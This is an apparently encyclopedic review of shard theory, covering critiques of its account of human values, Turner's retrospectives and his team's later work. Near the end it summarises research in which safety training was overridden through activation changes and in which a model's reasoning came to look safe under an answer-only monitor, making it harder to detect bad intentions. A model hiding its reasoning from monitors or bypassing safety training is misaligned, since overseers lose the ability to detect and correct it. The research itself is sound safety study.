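In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope rejected a different comparison, between AI training and evolution. Pope argued that the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and what they learn is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the mix of traits. Training a network involves no such loss between steps, so a single lifetime of learning is a closer match for AI training.

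There is better evidence for similarity in knowledge than in values. The brain recordings suggest that people and language models represent language in similar ways, but this is little evidence about the values either will form. Blind and sighted people also have much the same innate rewards, so their similar morals don't show that values would stay the same if the rewards changed. One commenter on the 2022 statement noted that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same societies as everyone else without coming to care about others in the usual way. The commenter took this as a sign that innate rewards matter a great deal. A designer who wanted to copy the human process would need to know what those rewards are, and the commenter added that nobody does.

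Daniel Filan raised another difficulty when he interviewed Pope. Pope had argued that how a learner generalizes depends heavily on its training data. Filan thought Pope should therefore expect people and language models to turn out quite different, because they learn from very different data. Pope answered, "Sort of," and pointed to unexpected regularities between kinds of data, citing language models that can learn to classify images from a few examples.

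### Miller's argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, published the most detailed criticism of shard theory's account of human values in October 2022. In *The heritability of human values*, he argued that Pope and Turner had reinvented a version of the blank slate, the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He thought decades of research on twins and adopted children contradicted it.

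Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for:

h² = V_G / V_P

Here V_G is the variation due to genes and V_P is the total variation. Researchers often estimate h² by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method, h² is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.35, its heritability is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation is the estimated effect of growing up in the same home.

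Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability of human traits was 0.49. He put the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent, and listed evidence of heritability for food preferences, religiosity and attitudes to dishonesty. The family home typically made little difference. This is awkward for a theory based on reinforcement. The same parents praise and scold the children in one home, who often share a school and a church, so one might expect them to have similar values.

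Miller also thought shard theory implied that genes have most of their influence before birth and experience matters more afterwards, so heritability should fall with age, but it often rises. For intelligence, he cited estimates of about 20 per cent in infancy and 80 per cent in adulthood. He added that genetic differences affect the structure of the whole cortex, not just the deeper reward circuits. He thought Turner's argument about learned concepts would equally prove that genes can't build a spine or a retina. Genes can build a retina without access to the finished organ, because variants that happen to build better retinas spread.

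Pope was surprised to find himself on the side of the blank slate. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in any trait, including values. He said that shard theory was mainly about how genes influence values and that it predicted no particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Pope and Turner had largely adopted, answered the point about age with an example. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her might grow up without hearing any, then discover them and take to them as an adult, when she meets more people and reads more widely. So people with similar innate rewards would drift toward similar lives, and heritability would rise with age. On the cortex, Byrnes said that the word "locally" in the original assumption was important. An untrained image-recognition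 network also has a large-scale layout, with each layer connected to the next, but it still has to learn everything it recognizes.

Another commenter thought Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were about evolution. Evolution can favour animals that avoid death, but Turner was asking what it changes in a growing brain to get that result. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with a fear of death in the abstract or a desire for banknotes.

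The trash-collecting agent's update rule shows that a value can be highly heritable even when genes act only through reward. Suppose the feature is now the sight of a sweet, and genes affect only how much reward sugar gives. The advantage A is 1 for some people and 0.5 for others, and everyone eats ten sweets. The weight on seeing a sweet reaches about 2.26 in the first group and 1.55 in the second, so their chances of reaching for the next sweet are about 91 and 82 per cent. Everyone has had the same experience, so genes account for all of the variation and heritability is 100 per cent, but no gene specifies anything about the learned concept of a sweet. With the same learning process, heritability would be zero if everyone got the same reward from sugar but some people had eaten three sweets and others ten.

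Genes could also act through the settings of the learning process. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though there was little selection pressure for built-in mathematics. Genes might adjust the learning rate or initial wiring of the brain regions that most people come to use for mathematics.

Miller's heritability figures are therefore compatible with the theory. The small effect of the family home is harder to explain. Pope and Turner would have to say that siblings mostly don't share the important reinforcement events, or that they respond differently to the same events because their reward circuits differ. Both explanations are possible, and Byrnes's story about Alice suggests how the second might work, but the 2022 statement predicted neither.

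Complex values are also harder to explain than a taste for sweets. Filan asked how genes that specify rewards for sugar and smiles could influence how often someone prays. Pope called this one of the harder cases. He suggested that genes might affect how rewarding people find awe, which would make some people more religious, or at least more spiritual. A circuit might detect awe from broad patterns of electrical activity, since researchers can classify emotions from such patterns with better-than-chance accuracy.

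This is plausible, but it requires innate circuits that detect emotions and learn which concepts go with them. The 2022 statement called the reward circuitry "crude", a word Byrnes said he wouldn't have used. He guessed that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. His version keeps the claim that people learn most of their specific desires, but it is compatible with much of what Miller wanted to call innate.

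Miller and Turner also argued about how much evolution can specify. Miller cited jumping spiders' extra eyes, which detect predators behind them, as an adaptation that in effect encodes a fear of death. He thought Turner was mistaking a failure of imagination for a limit on genes. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely and to care more about their own group, but he denied that it could specify a circuit that is active if and only if someone is thinking about death. He also asked whether anyone would notice the difference between a world where evolution could select for such thoughts directly and one where it couldn't. If nobody could tell, the success of evolutionary explanations doesn't refute Turner's claim, but ordinary behaviour doesn't support it either.

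### Instruction, imitation and deliberate choice

In 2024, a cognitive science graduate compared Chan's nine theses with research on memory, attention and emotion, and found that the theory described one kind of learning well and neglected the rest. Some of this research supports the theory. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned money later caught their attention more quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. This effect is very close to a shard, because past reward created it and a particular sight activates it.

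The experiment concerns bottom-up attention, in which something in the surroundings catches a person's notice. People also direct their attention from the top down, according to their goals, and the review linked this to a separate brain network. Someone reaching for a carton of juice may stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague. The review also argued that the ideas behind people's long-term plans come mostly from what others tell or show them, not from their own rewards. A child can learn from a chart that vegetables are healthy, without being rewarded for eating them. A commenter with 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience agreed that shard theory was right about networks trained by reinforcement but wrong about people, who choose explicit goals by a distinct process.

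Pope and Turner had an answer to part of this. Their theory includes shards that plan, so one desire can control another, as when the shopper avoids the sweets aisle. They could describe the person who leaves the colleague's juice alone in the same way. They had also said that their statement left moral philosophy, imitation and the absorption of culture for later posts, but Turner's later posts in the series were mostly about AI. These omissions matter because, if most of a person's principles come from other people, a theory of how rewards produce a liking for juice explains only the beginning of how human values form.

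The review also objected to the thesis that values depend little on a learner's design, since a dog with a person's experiences would presumably still have a dog's values. A reader replied that a dog's brain would produce different rewards and abilities, and therefore different reinforcement events. This reply defends the thesis by limiting it to learners with the same rewards and abilities, which makes it much less useful for comparing people with AI.

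### How much of it was new

One LessWrong reviewer thought that most of the theory's claims were true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. The reviewer thought similar claims already appeared in research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and in older models of the mind as a collection of agents. The new claims seemed confused to the reviewer, who gave Turner's argument about the genome as an example. The reviewer also thought that new words such as "shard" cut the theory's readers off from existing research and made it harder for outsiders to contribute.

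Other readers had noticed the resemblances. One quoted an account of how a lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its brain make "bids", a term shard theory also uses, for behaviours such as fleeing or building a nest, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. Another thought the theory resembled work in behavioural economics on preferences that people construct when they have to choose. The reply was that shard theory proposes where such preferences come from. Pope and Turner did not claim the neuroscience as their own, and one of them said the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes.

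A claim can be true without being original, and the reader who quoted the passage about lampreys took the match as independent support. The complaint about originality is stronger when combined with the reviewer's other complaint. The argument about the genome was among the newest parts of the human theory, and Turner has since lost more confidence in it than in any other part.

### What would test it

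A reader of the 2022 statement asked for falsifiable predictions and was told that the theory is easiest to falsify through its assumptions. It would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, or if evolution had built most of the mind as separate specialized modules. The whole theory is harder to test because people's shards depend on their individual histories, and different histories can produce almost any set of values.

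Pope and Turner said that the theory rules out, for example, people becoming timid among tall sunflowers. A reader replied that one could easily invent a reinforcement history to explain such timidity, in which sunflowers stand for nature and nature for calm. This is a fair criticism of explanations made after the fact, as most in the 2022 statement are. People often prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggested that this happens because immediate and distant rewards activate different shards, but admitted that they had no satisfying explanation of why they would. They also reported a pigeon experiment whose results seemed to contradict their account of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it.

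Readers proposed some tests. One prediction was that people who grew up with adults who kept their promises would be more willing to wait for a larger payment. This would be easy to measure but hard to interpret, since reliable parents also pass on their genes. Identical twins would allow a better test. Researchers could record what each twin received praise, comfort or treats for in childhood, and in what situations, then use this to predict how the twins' choices would later differ. Shard theory implies that the differences should be largest in situations similar to those in which the rewards differed, whereas a general effect of upbringing would appear in all situations.

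The 2022 statement proposed no study of this kind, and Team Shard ran its experiments on artificial networks. In June 2023, Pope broadened the original account by adding innate rules for emergencies such as salt deprivation and innate circuits that learn to find concepts. He still held that genes influence values mostly by shaping what and how people learn, and that they directly specify little beyond reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove.

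## How the authors judged the programme

The series of theoretical posts had ended half a year before Pope gave this broader account of human values in June 2023. Ngo complained that shard theory avoided the question of how rational agents arise. Turner replied that he had more to write but "got stuck and burned out" before he could get past the introductory material.

### Why the theoretical writing stopped

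The reply in its present form dates from the winter of 2023–24 at the earliest, since it mentions LessWrong's review of 2022 posts. Turner wrote that some readers had told him everyone already knew his ideas, or even that they themselves had invented them long before. He felt "gaslit", because these people didn't seem to understand the ideas they were claiming. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. And he had come to think that more theory was less important until he had confirmed some basic suspicions, such as that real networks develop several goals that depend on the situation. He believed the maze experiment later confirmed this suspicion.

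Turner didn't name the readers who had discouraged him. When Ngo asked whether he was one of them, Turner said no, and that he had basically always enjoyed their conversations, even when they disagreed. He also learned from the review that more people had appreciated the posts than he had realized at the time. Another participant offered to interview Turner and try writing the introductory material.

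In October 2024 Turner gave a somewhat different list of reasons for stopping. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference, he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet isn't very productive. As Turner remembered it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and then tell them about shard theory when they asked how he had done it. Neither list includes evidence against the theory. Turner stopped because he was worn out from arguing and thought experiments would achieve more.

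Turner had already made fun of himself for starting experiments so late. On 1 April 2023, three weeks after the first maze results, he published *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, an April Fools' post announcing that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model, has exactly 46 shards. These are the files that hold the model's weights, which programmers also call shards. In the post, Turner is mortified that he spent months arguing when he could have downloaded a model and looked, and he resolves to take only three months next time before running the first experiment. He also has GPT-4 describe some of the shards, including one that makes the model recommend one more LessWrong post before any action in the real world.

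When Turner later launched his own website, he wrote that LessWrong fell short of his standards for discourse and truth-seeking and that he no longer wanted to be there. His essays have continued to appear on LessWrong.

### Whether the theory says anything new about networks

Ngo also objected that the theory's literal content was mostly familiar. He thought it reframed the default view among machine learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

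Turner had always understood that default view as describing an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". He said shard theory was about heuristics that interlock and build on one another until they add up to intelligence, and about the order in which they form.

Suppose an agent meets 20 kinds of junction in its mazes and can head for 10 kinds of place. If it has a separate habit for every combination, it needs 200 habits. If 10 parts that choose a destination share the same 20 parts for handling junctions, it needs only 30 parts. The two agents might behave identically until they are trained to seek an eleventh kind of place, when the agent with separate habits would need 20 new ones and the agent with shared parts would need only one new part. Researchers could therefore test Turner's description by measuring how much training a new goal requires.

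The edits to the maze network fit the shared design better, since the mouse often walked competently to a false target. But a researcher who thinks of networks as heuristics can easily accept that some heuristics share parts. How much Turner's answer adds depends on how crude a version of the default view people hold, and neither he nor Ngo offered evidence about that. Shard theory's clearest distinguishing feature is its account of how simple parts grow into an agent, and Turner had conceded that this account has a substantial gap.

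By October 2024 Turner had condensed the theory into three claims. The first is that trained networks compute intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. The second is that influences on the networks' decisions specialize according to these abstractions, so a model might learn to write more positively whenever its feature for cars is active. Turner called the circuits behind such influences shards. The third is that an ensemble of shards produces the system's overall behaviour.

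This version is closer to Ngo's reading than the one Turner had defended against him. Few machine learning researchers would dispute the first claim, and the third uses the word "ensemble", which Turner had used for the view he was rejecting. The three claims also don't mention reinforcement, which was part of the 2022 definition of a shard, and a footnote extends them to systems trained only to predict. They therefore cover a language model that has only been pretrained, but they explain less about where its shards come from. Turner hadn't abandoned the idea of reinforcement, though. He suggested predicting how someone will behave on seeing their mother again by asking, among other things, whether the last visit had been a positive reinforcement event.

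Turner still thought the theory "broadly correct" but regretted how he had presented it. He and Pope had underestimated the work of explaining their first intuitions, so they never got far into the parts he found most interesting. He wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, so that others could criticize them more easily and he could more easily notice when he was going wrong. He also wished he had called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had confused people. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* had made a similar distinction. It described shard theory as a theory of human values and a frame for thinking about alignment, but not yet a theory of how values form in agents trained by reinforcement, because shard theory made too few concrete, formal predictions.

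Turner admitted that shards fit chatbots less naturally. He found it harder to say which shards made up Gemini's "motivations" than to reason about those of a person or the maze network, but he still considered the frame highly productive for language models. Like Udell in 2022, he thought good shards help even when the mixture is imperfect.

### How much credit the theory deserves

The case for shard theory as a frame rests largely on what people achieved with it, since a frame can be useful without ruling anything out. In March 2023 Turner wrote that he wouldn't have tried the maze project or its interventions without shard theory. He had found its reasoning very helpful throughout, and had some sense that it had led him to empirical truths sooner. He hadn't yet done "deep credit assignment", which he thought would come down to looking at his preregistered predictions and reasoning.

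Turner had many ideas in mind during the project, and shard theory was only one of them, so the project's success does not prove that the theory helped. A learner that has just received a reward has the same problem, because the reward alone does not show which of its actions brought it about.

Predictions recorded in advance help, because people can score them. One common method, the Brier score, takes the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1, so lower scores are better. Turner gave an 80 per cent chance that the cheese vector technique would work on at least seven of the 14 other maze networks, and a 30 per cent chance that his attempt at a top-right vector would work. Both succeeded, so he scores

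(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

His average score is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 per cent both times. Two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, and most of the error came from doubting an idea of his own that worked. Scoring these forecasts also does little to test shard theory, because they were about an editing technique and someone who had never heard of shards could have made the same ones.

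For that reason the scores need rivals. When two theories assign different probabilities to a result, the ratio of those probabilities measures how far the result favours one over the other. Five respondents to Turner's questionnaire had given between 60 and 85 per cent to the team's concluding that the mouse had one sub-policy for cheese and another for the corner. Even if shard theory had made this conclusion certain, the result would multiply the odds in the theory's favour, against these respondents, by only

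1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.2 to 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.7

Some of them may have been reasoning from shard theory, which would make them a poor comparison for it. A simple planner is a better comparison, but the effect of straight-line distance, which would count against such a planner, did not hold in the second batch of mazes.

A full assessment would also count the times the theory misled its users. The team expected a certain pattern in mice far from the corner because of the theory, and the reanalysis did not support it. The team was also wrong to expect that adding the cheese vector would make the mouse keener to reach the cheese, though it is hard to say whether shard theory caused that mistake or whether anyone might have made it. Turner's notes from the time might settle this. They also matter for his claim that the theory got him to the truth sooner, since he would have to show what he would otherwise have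 tried and how long it would have taken.

The largest success that anyone credits to shard theory is activation steering. MATS's *Team Shard*, a listing by the mentoring programme that began as SERI MATS, states that the theory "helped unlock" a range of empirical insights, but steering vectors are the only example it gives. MATS's *Alex Turner*, a profile of him as a mentor, traces the technique to the maze project. Turner said he wouldn't have tried that project without shard theory, so the theory's role was real but indirect. It led the team to study the maze network, while earlier work on truth vectors suggested subtracting activations. Critch had advised letting a success advertise the ideas behind it, and this one is much stronger as a case for experimenting on real networks than as evidence about how values form.

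The argument about reward more directly affected Turner's opinion of his own earlier work. In his doctoral research, he had proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and he had presented this as a formal theory of power-seeking. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the best-known paper from that work. The paper treats reward as the agent's goal, and he worried that it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are useful in practice for predicting what reinforcement learning produces.

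### What Turner and Pope worked on next

Turner began mentoring for MATS in the winter of 2023, and by that November he was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team. His MATS group is still called Team Shard. MATS lists steering vectors, gradient routing, unsupervised capability elicitation and robust unlearning as products of "the shard theory stream", but doesn't explain what the theory contributed to the last three.

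Gradient routing, from the summer of 2024, is the closest to it in spirit. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing applies a mask chosen by the researcher, so that an example changes only some of them. In simplified form,

change in weights = −η × m(x) × gradient

where η is a step size and m(x) holds one number per weight, depending on the example x. Suppose a text about viruses would ordinarily raise two weights by 0.4 each. With a mask of (0, 1), it leaves the first alone and raises only the second, and someone who later deletes the second weight removes what the network learned from that text. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the group used the method to put different behaviours in separate modules. Shard theory predicts that training will produce partly separate influences unprompted, whereas gradient routing imposes the separation, so its success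 doesn't confirm the prediction. If anything, the influence ran the other way, since the method led Turner to doubt his argument about the genome.

The work on elicitation, from the previous winter, extended steering. The researchers searched for changes to an early layer that would most alter later activations, then looked at what the model did, rather than picking a behaviour first and looking for its vector. Using a single prompt, they found changes that overrode a model's safety training and others that set off hidden behaviours. In early 2025 the group turned to unlearning, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, so a little retraining brings it back. The group found that training a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model made the capability much harder to restore.

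A project from the summer of 2025 is connected to the 2022 arguments, though Turner does not mention this in his summary. The researchers rewarded a model using a monitor that saw only its final answers. They found that the reasoning before the answers could also come to look safe, which made it less useful for detecting bad intentions. One cause was that safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers also reinforces the reasoning, much as in Turner's pizza example. In two of three settings, the group's remedies kept the reasoning easier to monitor with little or no loss of performance.

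Turner worked on consistency training at Google DeepMind between November 2024 and September 2025. This method teaches a model to ignore cues that shouldn't affect its answer. If a question about 2 + 2 comes with a remark that experts usually choose 5, the model learns to respond as it would have without the remark. One version trains it to give the same output, and another pushes its internal activations toward those it has on the plain question. Turner described this work in terms of consistency, though it could easily be described as weakening a shard for agreeing with people.

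Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, as NDTV reported in *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*. He wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he quit because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose, which he had spent months trying to stop or restrict from inside. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote the essay in July. MATS now lists him as an independent researcher working on "training invariants into model behavior", which continues the theme of consistency. MATS also invites theory-minded applicants to help put shard theory on a firmer mathematical footing, on a page that advertises its Winter 2027 cohort. Turner had hoped in 2024 to supervise such work, so the formal theory was still a plan four years after the first posts.

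Nearly all of these judgements are Turner's. He wrote the reply to Ngo, the retrospectives and the later defence of the reward essay, and he kept the name in use through his mentoring. Pope's most extensive discussion of the theory after 2022 is his AXRP interview of June 2023, in which he still argued that an AI should form its values as people do. The interview came before Turner published his regrets, so it can't show whether Pope shares them. Turner's statement that "Quintin and I" never got very far is his own judgement of their joint work.
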